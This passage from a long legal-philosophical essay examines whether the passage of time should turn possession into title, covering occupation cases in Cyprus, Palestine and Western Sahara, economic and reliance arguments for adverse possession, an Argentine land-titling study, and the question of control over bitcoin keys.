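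The Cypriot government also argued that the commission was awarding owners 2 to 6 per cent of what they were due. The judges were not convinced, because the government's figures included high interest rates and optimistic estimates of what fields could earn. They were right to doubt the figures, but the argument that money is an adequate substitute depends on fair payments.

### Two courts and the meaning of "impossible"

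The ICJ took a much stricter view of returning land in its 2024 opinion. It said that Israel must give back land and other property seized since 1967, evacuate all settlers from existing settlements and let displaced Palestinians return. Compensation may replace return only where return is "materially impossible". The applicants in *Demopoulos* had asked for the same test, but the Strasbourg judges rejected it as too rigid.

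More time had passed in the Palestinian case than in the Cypriot one, so time alone cannot explain the difference. The ICJ was stating what a government owes after an unlawful annexation and did not have to decide what should happen to any particular house. The Strasbourg court was deciding whether individual owners had an adequate remedy, and it expected politicians to settle the larger dispute. The two approaches could produce opposite results for a family that has lived in someone else's house for forty years. The Strasbourg approach handles that family's position better, but the ICJ's gives a government less reason to move its citizens in quickly and wait.

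Neither court treated the passage of time as giving the occupying state sovereignty. In Cyprus, time changed the remedy available to private owners but not which government had the right to rule. *Demopoulos* therefore also differs from Waldron's idea of supersession, under which a change in circumstances can make the possession itself just.

### Does power decide anyway?

A sceptic can reply that a title is worth little without soldiers to enforce it. Turkey still controlled northern Cyprus decades after *Loizidou*. According to Diakonia's *Two years on persistent defiance of international law in the occupied Palestinian* (2026), Israel's unlawful presence continued two years after the ICJ's opinion. Some governments have also begun to accept control that started with force.

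Western Sahara is the best recent example. In October 1975, when the territory was still a Spanish colony, the ICJ found that Morocco had no tie of sovereignty to it that would override its people's right to decide their future. Within weeks Morocco sent in troops and a mass march of civilians, and it now controls most of the territory. The United States recognised Moroccan sovereignty in December 2020, when Morocco agreed to establish relations with Israel. Israel recognised it in 2023, and in 2024 France said that the territory's present and future lay under Moroccan sovereignty. In October 2025 the UN Security Council backed talks based on Morocco's plan to give the territory autonomy under Moroccan rule.

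These decisions weaken the rule, which depends largely on states continuing to apply it. But they do not show that Morocco has gained title through the passage of time. The American decision was part of a diplomatic bargain, and other states cannot give away a right that belongs to the people of Western Sahara. The Security Council still called for a mutually acceptable solution that provides for self-determination. In October 2024, after nearly half a century of Moroccan control, the European Union's highest court ruled against trade and fisheries agreements with Morocco that covered the territory, because its people had not consented.

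Recognition can also be reversed, as Australia showed in 1975. For most of the Cold War, Soviet control of the Baltic states seemed likely to be permanent, even though their diplomats remained in the old legations. Force often decides who governs, sometimes for generations, but refusing to recognise the result keeps the original claim available if the balance of power changes. It may never change, and in the meantime residents may need passports, secure homes and courts that other countries will accept.

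## Stability as a reason for letting time make title

Many countries let a private trespasser become an owner after enough time, although international law now denies title to a state that seizes land by force, however long it stays. Lawyers usually defend the private rule by saying that property has to be stable. They may mean that evidence decays, that buyers and lenders need old claims to end, that owners should watch their property, or that undoing an old transfer eventually does more harm than good. These arguments have different premises, and a good land register weakens some of them much more than others.

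### Evidence decays

Witnesses die, memories fade, and people lose or forge documents, so courts make more mistakes about old events than recent ones. Trials about old events also cost more. After enough time, a trial is likely to be expensive and its result unreliable, so the law should set a deadline for claims. A deadline also gives owners a reason to sue while the evidence is fresh.

In *Past and Future*, Richard Epstein (1986) argues against demanding stronger proof from late claimants instead of barring their claims. He says that lost evidence helps whoever has the weaker case, just as odd bounces on a rough tennis court help the weaker player, and that a higher standard of proof would still leave people fighting over late claims.

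The rule also helps rightful owners. A family that bought its farm honestly but lost the deed can rely on its long possession. Epstein quotes the law professor Henry Ballantine, who wrote in 1918 that the deadline was meant to settle titles automatically, not to reward trespassers or punish careless owners. Epstein thinks the rule can't protect everyone else without also benefiting some trespassers.

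The stability argument seems weak when nobody disputes the facts, as with the theft of the Cassirers' Pissarro. Epstein answers that if the deadline applied only to doubtful claims, courts would need a trial to identify them. This is a good answer unless the law has some simpler way to tell doubtful claims from clear ones.

### Buyers and lenders need an end to old claims

People pay less for land, or refuse to lend on it, if a stranger might turn up with a better title. The oldest claims are the most expensive to check and usually worth the least. If the law extinguishes them after a fixed time, land becomes easier to sell and mortgage, and claimants as a group lose little.

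Merrill, in *Time, Property Rights, and the Common Law*, a round table that he edited in 1986, called stability the most important argument for letting time make title. Over the decades a title can collect unpaid builders' claims, mortgages that nobody formally cancelled and rights of former spouses. Merrill compared adverse possession to a broom that sweeps away another layer of these claims each year. Without adverse possession, a buyer might have to trace the title back to its origin, find the present heirs of every old claimant and pay each of them to sign a release.

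Even a tiny risk of losing land can be expensive to assess. A one-in-ten-thousand chance of losing a $100,000 field is an expected loss of only $10, but a lawyer would charge far more than that to establish that the chance is so small.

The economist Robert Cooter told the same round table that the law clears some property of old claims immediately. Merchants once used written promises to pay almost like cash, and judges protected anyone who took one honestly. They did so because the notes would have lost value at every exchange if each holder had to worry about earlier holders' claims. Cooter predicted that the more often land changes hands, the shorter its limitation period should be.

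But clearing old paper claims is different from giving land to someone who has no paper claim. Many American states have separate statutes or guidelines that limit how far back a buyer must search. Baker, Miceli and colleagues (2002), in *Optimal Title Search*, argue that searching the whole record is generally not worthwhile, because older records are worse and more expensive to search. A legislature could therefore cut off claims based on old documents without helping squatters.

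Adverse possession also creates a problem for buyers, because it gives valid claims to people who don't appear in any record. Robert Ellickson (1986), in *Adverse Possession and Perpetuities Law*, points out that a buyer must then inspect the land, pay for insurance or accept the risk.

### Owners should watch their property

An owner can usually discover an intruder easily by visiting the land. If owners can lose their title through neglect, they have a reason to visit, and they will catch most problems before anyone builds a house in the wrong place. On this argument, owners who fail to object in time should lose the land.

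At the round table, the law professor Alan Schwartz took this reasoning furthest. He thought the original owner could usually prevent the problem at the lowest cost, and he saw no need for even a five-year period. An owner could drive round the land every two years and tell anyone there to leave. Ellickson asked why, in that case, the period should not be thirty days, and why the risk should fall on a passive owner instead of the person who enters the land.

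Cooter gave a better reason for caution, which is that a trespasser who gains title gets what the owner loses, whereas nobody profits from causing a car accident. A very short period would encourage people to look for unwatched land, and owners would then have to spend more on guarding it.

This seems the weakest of the four arguments. Some owners want to leave their land alone, and may have bought a wood for that purpose. The argument does support a more modest duty to answer when someone gives notice of a claim. English law now places roughly this duty on registered owners.

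### Undoing old transfers eventually costs more than it gains

Epstein's main argument concerns rectification, his term for putting right an old wrong. The benefit of restoring land to its former owner stays about the same over time, or falls. The drawbacks keep growing, because the facts become harder to establish and there is more to unwind. Eventually, Epstein writes, "the lines cross", and returning the land does more harm than good. If judges looked for that point in each case, they would create the same expense and uncertainty that the rule is meant to prevent, so the legislature should set a fixed number of years.

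He imagines a court that gives claimants a 60 per cent chance of a hearing if they sue within ten years but only 25 per cent after twenty. Nobody could plan around those odds, and many people would still think it worth suing. The Oneidas faced similar uncertainty. The Supreme Court let them seek damages in 1985 for a sale made 190 years earlier, but in 2005 it counted a delay of about two centuries against them when they claimed a tax exemption.

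The rectification argument applies even when everyone knows who took the land and the owner was not careless. It is the broadest of the four arguments, but also the hardest on owners, because it lets other people's savings outweigh their loss. Epstein, who usually defends strong property rights, replies that everyone can expect to gain, since each person is about as likely to need protection from an old claim as to have one, and everyone benefits from cheaper courts and more secure titles. Ellickson answers that this is ordinary utilitarian reasoning, even if Epstein calls it something else.

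The assumption of equal odds is harder to defend. It is reasonable for neighbours with misplaced fences, who might gain from one mistake and lose from the next, but not when the same side does all the taking, as New York did with the Oneidas. Epstein concedes that habitual wrongdoers may come out ahead and suggests extra penalties for them if the owner sues in time, but this doesn't help an owner who could not sue.

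### What is a loss in twenty years worth today?

Suppose Dana owns a field worth $100,000 in a distant state. A squatter moves in today, she never checks, and the limitation period is twenty years. The present value of her loss is $100,000 divided by (1 + *r*)²⁰, where *r* is the yearly interest rate. At 3 per cent, that is about $55,400, the amount Dana would have to put in the bank today to replace the field in twenty years. At 5 per cent, it is about $37,700.

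She can avoid the loss by inspecting the field once every limitation period, early enough to sue before time runs out. If each inspection costs $300, she spends $60 a year under a five-year period and $15 a year under a twenty-year one.

A buyer has the opposite interest. Suppose the law extinguishes any claim older than the limitation period, so the buyer must search the records back that far. At $20 per year of records, a search costs $100 under a five-year rule and $400 under a twenty-year rule. If the field changes hands every ten years, those costs average $10 and $40 a year.

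| Limitation period | Dana's loss today at 3% | Dana's loss today at 5% | Inspection per year | Title search per year | Inspection and search per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $86,300 | $78,400 | $60 | $10 | $70 |
| 10 years | $74,400 | $61,400 | $30 | $20 | $50 |
| 20 years | $55,400 | $37,700 | $15 | $40 | $55 |
| 30 years | $41,200 | $23,100 | $10 | $60 | $70 |

A longer period protects Dana by making any loss more distant and letting her inspect less often, but it makes the buyer search further back. With these invented prices, the combined cost is lowest at about twelve years. Dana may also pay part of the buyer's cost when she sells, because buyers will offer less for land that is expensive to check.

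The discounting assumes that the field will still be worth $100,000 in twenty years. If its value grows by 3 per cent a year, discounting at 3 per cent does not reduce the loss. The calculation therefore suits ordinary pasture better than land like Pye's, which the company hoped to build on.

The last column also leaves out the value of the field. Economists usually leave it out because the squatter gains what Dana loses, so society as a whole is no poorer. That makes sense when adding up total wealth, but losing the field is most of what Dana would complain about.

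Ellickson made a fuller version of this comparison. He added the anxiety and resentment of people who lose land, the money trespassers spend looking for easy targets, and the cost of lawsuits. He also noted that very short periods are bad for buyers too, since a one-hour period would force a buyer to inspect the land within minutes of completing the purchase. His total was lowest at about ten years and varied little between five and fifteen. But he drew the curves from intuition and warned readers not to take the exact figure seriously. He also admitted knowing that 32 states already had periods in that range, which may have influenced his drawing.

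### Why American states chose different periods

Baker, Miceli and colleagues (2001), in *Property Rights by Squatting*, tested whether a trade-off like Dana's helps explain why the period differs so much from state to state. They start from the idea that a time limit can make ownership more valuable, because every owner faces two risks. Someone with an older title may reclaim the land, and a squatter may take it in future. A short period reduces the first risk, while a long one makes it easier to guard against the second.

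Two of the four researchers set out the mathematics in Miceli and Sirmans (2003), *Time-Limited Property Rights and Investment Incentives*. Let *t* be the length of the period, *p*(*t*) the chance that a past owner reclaims the land, and *m*(*t*) the cost of watching it. An owner who invests *x* dollars in land that will then be worth *V*(*x*) chooses *x* to maximise

(1 − *p*(*t*))*V*(*x*) − *x* − *m*(*t*).

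A longer period raises *p* and so discourages building. For example, a barn that costs $100,000 and adds $105,000 to the value of the land is worth building on a secure title. If the owner has a one-in-ten chance of losing the land, the expected gain falls to $94,500 and the barn is no longer worth building. The best period is the one at which another year would discourage just enough building to cancel the saving on inspections:

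*p*(*t*)*V*′(*x*) × d*x*/d*t* = *m*′(*t*).

Both sides are negative because a longer period reduces both investment and the cost of watching the land. In the model, the land is equally valuable to society whoever ends up with it, so fairness to the former owner does not affect the answer.

The 2001 study used data from 46 states and found evidence consistent with this theory, though some of the measurements were indirect. In a passage quoted by the blog post *variable spotting graveyard shift* (2008), the researchers use the share of a state's population in prison to indicate how well its legal system works. They reasoned that a state which catches property criminals probably also has effective civil courts. The blogger objected that a large prison population mainly shows a willingness to prosecute. This is fair, since a state can imprison many people and still take years to hear a boundary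 dispute.

At the round table, the economist David Haddock described a 1986 study of the same question by Jeffry Netter, Philip Hersch and William Manson. They compared the periods with land values and with how fast each state's economy had grown over the previous ten years. They used the date of the state's constitution to estimate when it had chosen its period, because legislatures rarely revisited the question. Periods tended to be shorter where land was worth more and longer where the economy was growing faster. The researchers had predicted both results, because secure title matters more on valuable land and rapid building removes the landmarks that absent owners use to check their boundaries.

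These studies show that the periods vary roughly as the theory predicts, but they don't show that lawmakers had the theory in mind. Twenty years was once the usual American period because England had adopted it in 1623, and some states may simply have kept it. Merrill doubted that land values and development could explain a difference as large as that between five years and twenty. He thought having a clear period mattered more than its exact length, because owners can adjust how often they inspect their land.

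The periods required for adverse possession have generally become shorter. Epstein suggests that medieval landowners needed more time because war, plague or a crusade might keep them away, and Ellickson adds that barbed wire and aeroplanes made land easier to watch. Satellite images have presumably made it easier still.

### What does a reliable register change?

A conclusive register would have made the old evidence in *Pye* unnecessary, and buyers of registered land need not trace old deeds. The arguments from evidence and from marketable title are therefore much weaker for registered land. A register also separates clear titles from doubtful ones without a trial, which provides the cheap test missing from Epstein's argument.

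*Jagged Edges* reports the criticism that adverse possession makes a land register less reliable, because the registered owner may already have lost the land to someone not on the register. It adds that possession tends to follow hedges and tree lines, so successful claims can leave awkwardly shaped plots. It cites research in Ohio by the economists Gary Libecap and Dean Lueck, who found that rectangular plots were worth as much as 20 to 30 per cent more than irregular ones and led to fewer disputes. However, they were comparing whole systems of dividing land, so moving one garden fence probably lowers land value by much less.

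Some public records are less reliable. In most of the United States, a public office files copies of deeds but leaves buyers to work out who owns the land. Under the Torrens system, a form of land registration used in some other countries and a few American districts, the state certifies the owner. Someone who lost land through an earlier fraud or error can usually claim money from a public fund, but not the land itself. Miceli and Sirmans treat this as a limitation period of zero for past claims. The Torrens system gives buyers the security Merrill wanted without giving squatters anything.

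Registration seems to be valuable to owners. Cook County, Illinois, introduced it after the Chicago fire of 1871 destroyed nearly all the local land records. Miceli, Sirmans and two colleagues later found that land there was worth more under registration than under the older system, after they adjusted for owners with doubtful titles being more likely to register.

Defenders of adverse possession reply that even good registers contain boundary errors and go out of date. Helmholz told the round table that most cases involve a mistaken boundary and only a small share involve squatters. People usually discover such mistakes when someone sells the land. The register is often too imprecise to settle a boundary dispute, as in Consett, and it may also name an owner who died years ago.

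This is a good defence of a narrow rule for boundaries and missing owners, like the one England adopted in 2002, but not of the older rule under which Pye lost its fields.

The other two arguments depend less on the quality of the records. Owners still need to notice what is happening on their land, although a register makes it easy to warn them. If a house now stands on a strip of garden, demolishing it costs just as much even when a perfect register shows who owned the strip.

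### Would it be fairer to pay the former owner?

The four arguments are reasons to leave the possession undisturbed, but they do not show that the possessor has earned the land. Most of them would still apply if the possessor had to pay for it. Merrill's proposal to charge knowing trespassers builds on this. At the round table he set the price at the land's market value when the trespasser first entered. The trespasser would owe this debt personally, so a later buyer of the land would not be liable for it.

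Paying owners who lose their title protects buyers, but a court would still need old evidence to decide who owned the land decades ago and what the trespasser knew then. One solution would be to pay only owners named in the register, and to give them a short deadline for claiming after the title passes.

The date of the valuation also matters. If Dana received $100,000 twenty years after the squatter arrived, without interest, the payment would be worth only $55,400 on the day of entry, discounted at 3 per cent a year, and she would still bear nearly half the loss. Adding interest would make up the difference, but an owner who expects full payment has less reason to check on the land.

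Some possessors could not afford to pay, and an honest neighbour might have to sell a house to pay for a strip of garden. A public fund like those in Torrens systems would avoid this by charging a small fee on every registration. It would also fit Epstein's claim that everyone gains from secure titles, because the people who gain would compensate the person who loses. The fund would need to recover its money from deliberate trespassers, or it would be paying for land they had set out to take.

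Money cannot fully compensate an owner who would never have sold at the market price. For registered land, asking the owner before title transfers, as England now does, protects the owner better than compensation. Compensation makes the most sense when the owner objects in time and loses the land anyway, as Alistdair Brown did in Consett.

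## Reliance as a reason for letting time make title

People make plans, spend money and form attachments because they expect to keep the land they hold, and defenders of adverse possession argue that after long enough the law should protect them. A perfect land register would weaken the arguments from lost evidence and market certainty, but it would not weaken this one, because a family would find it just as hard to leave a farm after thirty years.

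### Hume and Burke on old possessions

David Hume gave an early version of the argument in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He thought property rests on conventions, which people follow because everyone is better off when it is clear who may use what. Under one convention, a thing belongs to its first possessor. But nobody can trace most things back that far, and Hume thought long possession is sufficient for title when the origin is obscure.

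Missing evidence was only part of Hume's reasoning. He wrote that a title that is certain today "will seem obscure and doubtful fifty years hence", however well someone can prove the facts, because distant events have little influence on the mind. People also grow fond of what they have long used, and can easily live without things they never had. Hume concluded that title comes from people's feelings about an object, which time changes without changing the object itself.

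This describes possessors and onlookers better than it describes people who have lost something. The Oneidas still wanted their land back after two centuries. If a court can still verify a claim, it is also doubtful that the court should reject it because most people have stopped caring about it. Hume would presumably answer that conventions only work if people accept them, and that people more readily accept a rule that fits how they already think.

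Edmund Burke, a member of the British Parliament, used prescription to defend established property against governments. After the French National Assembly put the Church's land at the nation's disposal in November 1789, Burke accused it in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790) of rejecting prescription, which he considered part of the law of nature. In a letter that year he admitted that many estates may have begun in violence, "but it is old violence", and he thought time had made them lawful.

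Burke was right that few large estates would survive a full enquiry into their origins. But his argument protects anyone who has held land for long enough, including people he would have opposed. The French state confiscated the Church's land and sold it to private buyers. Little more than a decade after the confiscation, in 1801, the pope agreed for the sake of peace not to disturb the buyers, whose holdings were by then too established to undo.

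### Why would peace be worth more after twenty years?

In *The Path of the Law* (1897), Oliver Wendell Holmes asked what could justify taking away people's rights because time had passed. He thought lost evidence was a secondary matter. He also doubted the usual appeal to peace, asking "why is peace more desirable after twenty years than before?" He noted that old quarrels tend to die down without a statute.

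Holmes argued that lawyers should look at the person who gains the right instead of the one who loses it. Something you have long used as your own "takes root in your being", and you will resent losing it "however you came by it". Serkin (2022), in *What Property Does*, quotes a 1907 letter in which Holmes compared a man to a tree growing in the cleft of a rock. Once the roots have grown to fit the rock, nobody can move the tree without endangering its life.

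Holmes gave an example to show that the reason for the rule could change the result of a case. A man openly uses a path across someone's land for twenty years. The landowner believes the man has permission, having once given it to a person who seemed to be the man's agent but was not. If the law grants rights of way to punish careless owners, the man gains nothing, since this owner made a reasonable mistake, but if it grants them to protect people who have grown used to a path, he has a good claim. Holmes thought the owner should bear the risk of being wrong about the permission.

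The owner may also be attached to the land, as Titina Loizidou was to hers in Kyrenia. Holmes replied that an owner who does nothing gradually becomes detached from the land while someone else becomes attached to it. He therefore answers the owner's complaint by relying on the owner's neglect, which he had rejected as the basis of the rule. That answer does not work against people like Loizidou, who had no way to get their land back.

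### Does eviction hurt more than getting land back helps?

The judge and economist Richard Posner read Holmes as making a point about diminishing marginal utility, the tendency of each extra dollar to matter less than the last. Stake (2001), in *The Uneasy Case for Adverse Possession*, preferred a psychological explanation, loss aversion, which is the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain.

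In a simple version of the argument, gaining a field would bring either the possessor or the former owner a benefit of *v*, and losing something feels λ times as bad as gaining it feels good. Evicting the possessor does harm of λ*v* and gives the former owner a benefit of *v*, so the net harm is (λ − 1)*v*. If λ is 2, the eviction hurts the possessor twice as much as it helps the former owner. But if the former owner still feels the land as a loss, returning it relieves harm of λ*v*, which cancels out the harm to the possessor. The argument therefore works only if the former owner has got used to being without the land.

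The court's decision also matters because it will probably last. If the parties could easily trade afterwards, the land would end up with whoever valued it more, whatever the court decided. Stake argued that a court's allocation of land can be permanent. A 1999 study by Ward Farnsworth supports this. He asked lawyers about some twenty nuisance cases, mostly disputes between neighbours, and found that the parties had not bargained after judgment in any of them.

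There is decent evidence that people value what they hold. Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler (1990) found that people who had just received a mug asked about twice as much to sell it as others would pay for one. Alexander Brown, Taisuke Imai and colleagues (2024) combined 607 published estimates of loss aversion and found that losses counted for about twice as much as gains on average. But Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler (2005) made the gap in mug prices disappear by giving participants training, practice and anonymity. David Gal and Derek Rucker (2018) argued that other causes, such as a preference for leaving things as they are, explain many of the results better.

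The evidence for the other half of the argument is much weaker. Few of these studies involved anyone losing a home or a farm, and none followed a dispossessed owner for twenty years. Serkin cites a 1998 study by Michal Strahilevitz and George Loewenstein, which found that people valued an object more the longer they had owned it. That supports the possessor's case. But the study also found that people valued an object more if they had owned it in the past, which supports the former owner's.

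Some economists now think that people measure losses against what they recently expected to have. On that view, squatters who expect the owner to return any day would feel the loss less than people who believe the land is theirs. The psychology therefore gives some support to protecting honest neighbours like the Ridleys, and less to protecting knowing trespassers. Stake thought the case for adverse possession was useful but "not overwhelming".

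### Reliance on people and reliance on things

The law professor Joseph Singer gave reliance a larger role in *The Reliance Interest in Property* (1988). He began with the closure of steelworks in Youngstown, Ohio. The workers wanted to buy the plant, but U.S. Steel refused to sell, and the courts held that the workers had no right to it. Singer argued that people who have legitimately relied on a relationship with an owner can gain rights in the owner's property. He thought it misleading to look for a single owner when several people have interests in the same thing.

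Adverse possession was one of his examples, because a possessor's reliance usually grows over time. The argument works well for neighbours who have both treated a hedge as the boundary for thirty years, but less well for a squatter on land whose owner lives abroad, because the squatter and the owner have no relationship.

Serkin avoids this problem by looking at reliance on resources instead of relationships. He defines reliance as behaviour based on a belief about having something in future, such as planting a field in order to harvest it. A buyer's reliance begins at the sale, but other reliance develops slowly through repeated use. Serkin argues that property law generally lets slow changes of this kind alter people's rights while resisting sudden ones. For example, a legal boundary marked by a river moves with the river if it shifts gradually, but stays where it was if a flood cuts a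 new channel overnight.

On this account, the possessor's reliance grows over the limitation period while the owner's fades, until the possessor's is stronger. Ploughing and fencing matter as evidence of reliance, so judges need not decide whether the possessor's use of the land deserves a reward. Serkin thinks New York's highest court wrongly decided the 1952 case of the man with the shack and the garage, apparently because the judges looked down on how he used the land.

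The claim about fading reliance is the weak point, because an owner can be careless about land that matters a great deal to them. Serkin treats an owner's failure to stop someone else's use as good evidence that the owner no longer relies on the land. It often is, but Pye relied on its fields more as its building plans advanced and still failed to protect them.

Theories of this kind may also be based on the wrong kind of case. According to the ALI Adviser's *Who Needs Adverse Possession?*, an abstract of Shoked's article, scholars defend the rule by imagining a squatter who is more committed to the land than its owner. In the more common boundary dispute, both neighbours may be equally committed to their homes, and neither has thought much about the strip between them.

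### Katz and the vacant position

Katz bases her defence of adverse possession on the function of owners rather than on anyone's attachment to the land or investment in it. In her view, an owner's main function is to decide what a thing is for, so that other people can plan around that decision. If an owner stops doing this, nobody is in charge of the land and its users have no agreed way to settle their differences. A squatter who openly takes charge takes over the owner's function.

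She compares this to a bloodless coup. People need some government, so there is good reason to recognise whoever is effectively governing, even if they had no right to take power. She distinguishes squatters from thieves, who use stealth or force to keep something while accepting that it belongs to someone else. A squatter publicly claims to be the owner. On this view, a squatter who offers in writing to buy the land defeats their own claim, because they are accepting the owner's authority. The squatter need not be honest, hard-working or attached to the place.

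For Katz, however, the squatter must have displaced the owner's plans, so she supports a version of the old rule from *Leigh v Jack*, which the House of Lords rejected in *Pye*. She thinks a developer holding land for future building is still deciding what it is for. The developer in *Pye* would probably have kept its fields under her test, because the squatters' grazing did not stop it from pursuing planning permission.

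Katz's theory fits the present English rules for registered land quite well, because the position of owner looks vacant when the registered owner does not answer a notice, but usually not when the owner objects. The theory is less convincing when an absent owner comes back and sues, because two people are then willing to take charge and the court could avoid a vacancy by choosing either of them. Katz can say that the squatter already holds the position, but that is a reason to keep the squatter there only if replacing them would do some harm, most obviously to stability and reliance. Her theory also does not explain why the squatter should have the land for free.

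### An accidental experiment near Buenos Aires

The effect of secure title on people's behaviour is hard to measure because families who obtain it usually differ from those who do not. Galiani and Schargrodsky (2010), in *Property Rights for the Poor*, found a place where chance had largely removed that difference.

In 1981 about 1,800 families, organised through a Catholic chapel, occupied wasteland in San Francisco Solano, on the outskirts of Buenos Aires. They thought it belonged to the state, but it consisted of thirteen tracts with different private owners. In 1984 the provincial legislature passed a law to buy out the owners and give the squatters title. Eight owners accepted the government's offer, and families on their tracts received titles from 1989. Five went to court for more money. One of those cases ended and families on that tract received titles in 1998, but the other four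 were still unresolved when the researchers published their results.

The squatters could not have known in 1981 which owners would later accept. The parcels were adjacent and nearly identical, and the families had similar backgrounds when they arrived. The researchers focused on families who had moved in before the owners made their decisions. They dated the arrivals by asking where people had been living when Diego Maradona scored his "Hand of God" goal in the 1986 World Cup, an event Argentines were likely to remember.

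They surveyed the area in 2003, sent architects to assess the houses, and went back in 2007 to ask about the children's schooling.

| Outcome | Without title | With title |
|---|---|---|
| Houses with good walls | 50% | 70% |
| Houses with a good roof | 32% | 47% |
| Average built area | 67.6 m² | 75.9 m² |
| People per household | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| Children finishing secondary school | 26% | 53% |

Galiani and Schargrodsky found only a modest effect on access to credit and none on the earnings of household heads. Families with titles were no more likely to own goods such as refrigerators, so they had probably not just become richer and spent more on everything. The titles seem to have made building more worthwhile, but the study could not separate the effect of security against eviction from that of being able to sell the house later.

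Some families had moved away before the survey, slightly more of them from untitled parcels. To check whether this affected the results, the researchers looked separately at families who received their titles in 1998, who had left at about the same rate as the untitled group, and found similar effects on housing. Cameron, Whitney and Winters (2015), in *The effects of land titling on the urban poor*, reproduced the original results and found that they held under other methods. They had to use variables constructed by the first team because the raw data and questionnaires were unavailable.

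This is good evidence that people invest more when their title is secure. It supports ending uncertainty about ownership but does not show that a long limitation period is a good way to end it. A squatter who knows they lack title and must wait twelve or twenty years to get it has reason to build cheaply in the meantime. The Argentine families got their titles because the government bought the land, and some had them within eight years.

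The study also cannot show that the squatters deserved the land. Its comparison works only because the families with titles had done no more to earn them than their neighbours had. Galiani and Schargrodsky do not weigh the families' gains against the former owners' losses, or settle whether the titles encouraged people to occupy land elsewhere, which could reduce the security of other owners.

Even the new titles soon became unreliable. Galiani and Schargrodsky (2016), in *The Deregularization of Land Titles*, checked 368 titled parcels in late 2010 and found that the legal owner was no longer the real owner of 28.8 per cent of them. Families had completed the legal steps after only 10 of 72 deaths, probably because the fees were too high for such low-value land. The people living on these parcels may eventually need prescription, or another government scheme, to make the records match the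 real ownership.

### Is the argument circular?

If the law never gave title to long possessors, a sensible person would not count on keeping someone else's land. So possessors' reliance seems reasonable only because the law already protects it, in which case their reliance cannot be the reason for that protection. The law professor Glen Robinson argued similarly about property in general in 1991, saying that people's legal rights are the only basis for working out what they expect.

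Serkin replies that law influences what people rely on but does not fully determine it. In South Boston, residents who clear a parking space after a snowstorm expect to keep it for a while because of local custom. Singer's *The Rule of Reason in Property Law* (2013) makes a similar point about boundaries. Neighbours base their expectations on where the fence has always been, and few read the deeds, so enforcing the deeds strictly may upset more expectations than it protects.

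The Argentine families offer some support for this. Those without titles still built houses averaging 68 square metres on land that had been empty. But the 1984 law had promised them titles, which gave them some legal encouragement. They also built less than their neighbours with titles, so the law affected how much they were willing to risk.

The circularity objection has little force against honest possessors. The Ridleys looked after their garden because they mistakenly thought they owned it. They were relying on the ordinary rule that owners keep their property, and would have done the same if adverse possession had never existed.

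The objection is much stronger against someone who knows the land belongs to another person and counts on the limitation period running out, because that reliance depends on the rule it is supposed to justify. A legislature could remove this reliance by changing the rule for the future, as long as it gave people who had already relied on the old rule some time to adjust.

The owner's expectations also depend on law. When Pye bought its fields, a twelve-year limit was already in force, so it had no legal basis for expecting to keep them if it ignored an occupier for that long. If reliance that depends on law does not count, then the owner's reliance does not count either.

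### Should a wrongdoer's reliance count?

Holmes wrote that people resent losing what they have long used "however you came by it", but how someone came by a thing seems to matter a great deal. A man who moves into a house he knows belongs to someone else becomes attached to it through his own wrongdoing, and if that attachment helps him keep the house, he has created his own defence.

Serkin answers that knowing trespassers also come to rely on what they possess, but more slowly. He gives the example of a jacket a guest leaves behind after a party. The host puts it in a closet, later starts wearing it, and eventually thinks of it as theirs. He would therefore let knowing trespassers gain title, but make them wait longer than honest ones.

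A longer period seems sensible for knowing trespassers because they could have avoided the problem by asking the owner. Differences in how fast people form attachments are a poor reason for it. Some trespassers become attached very quickly, and a thief who grows attached to stolen property should not get title sooner than one who doesn't. The reliance argument therefore needs a moral test of whose reliance counts, which psychology cannot provide.

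The case for protecting the Grahams was doubtful even without that test. Michael Graham had worked the fields for years, but by his own account he was not counting on keeping them.

Innocent third parties have a much better claim. Merrill pointed out in 1985 that buyers, lenders and tenants often treat possession as a cheap substitute for a full title search. In *Yourik v. Mallonee* (2007), a Maryland appeal court also cited the interests of people who deal with an adverse possessor in explaining the doctrine. If a squatter sells a house to a family who know nothing of its history, the family have done nothing wrong, and taking their home could do them great harm.

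The strength of their claim depends on what they could have found out. A buyer of registered land in England can look up the owner, so it is hard to rely innocently on a seller who is not on the register. The homeowners in Richmond have a stronger claim because they bought from the registered owners.

The law could protect these people without letting the original wrongdoer profit, by charging the trespasser and leaving later buyers alone, as Merrill proposed. It can also protect reliance without transferring title. In many American states, an honest occupier who loses land can claim the value of their improvements. That would be enough for someone who had built a barn on the wrong side of a boundary, but it would not help much if they had built their home there.

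## Bitcoin keys and property held by autonomous AI

The arguments from stability and reliance both assume someone has held a thing for years while its owner could have objected. This is hard to establish for bitcoin, which exists only as entries in a shared public ledger, and harder when software holds it and no human is in charge. In 2025 anonymous claimants announced they would take over more than 39,000 inactive bitcoin addresses unless the owners replied within ninety days. They are now asking a New York court to confirm their title. AI systems cannot own property under present law, but some legal scholars have begun to plan for systems that earn money and outlast the people who set them up.

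### Two people can hold the same key

Bitcoin's ledger, the blockchain, records how many coins sit at each address, which works roughly like an account number. Anyone who knows an address's private key, a secret number, can transfer its coins. The computers that maintain the ledger check the key but not who is using it. Control of a digital asset means the practical power to use or transfer it and to keep others from doing so. For bitcoin, this power usually comes from holding the key.

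Someone who possesses a field keeps other people off it, but a bitcoin key is information that anyone who sees it can copy. Suppose an employee photographs Rosa's key. Rosa has lost nothing yet, but both of them can now spend her coins. Either can shut the other out only by moving the coins to a new address, and whoever does that first gets them all. A thief with a copied key therefore has no reason to wait twelve years, and if the thief did wait, Rosa would see no sign that anyone else had the key.

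Bitcoin's public ledger shows transfers but not who made them. On 16 November 2026, 75 bitcoin left an address dating from February 2011 that the New York claimants say is theirs. According to EconoTimes' *New York Lawsuit Lists Bitcoin (BTC) Address That Sent 75 BTC* (2026), the transfer identifies neither the spender nor the legal owner. The spender could have been the original owner, an heir or a thief. A land register has the opposite weakness, since it names the owner but doesn't show who is on the land.

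An owner who loses the only copy of a key keeps title to the coins but can never use them. Nobody else gains control of them either.

### What the new statutes settle

English law traditionally recognised two kinds of personal property: physical things that people can possess, and rights that they can enforce only by suing, such as debts. Bitcoin fits neither category, but the Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025, which became law that December, provides that something can be property even if it fits neither. The Act is very short and does not define control or explain how anyone gains or loses title, so the courts will have to work that out.

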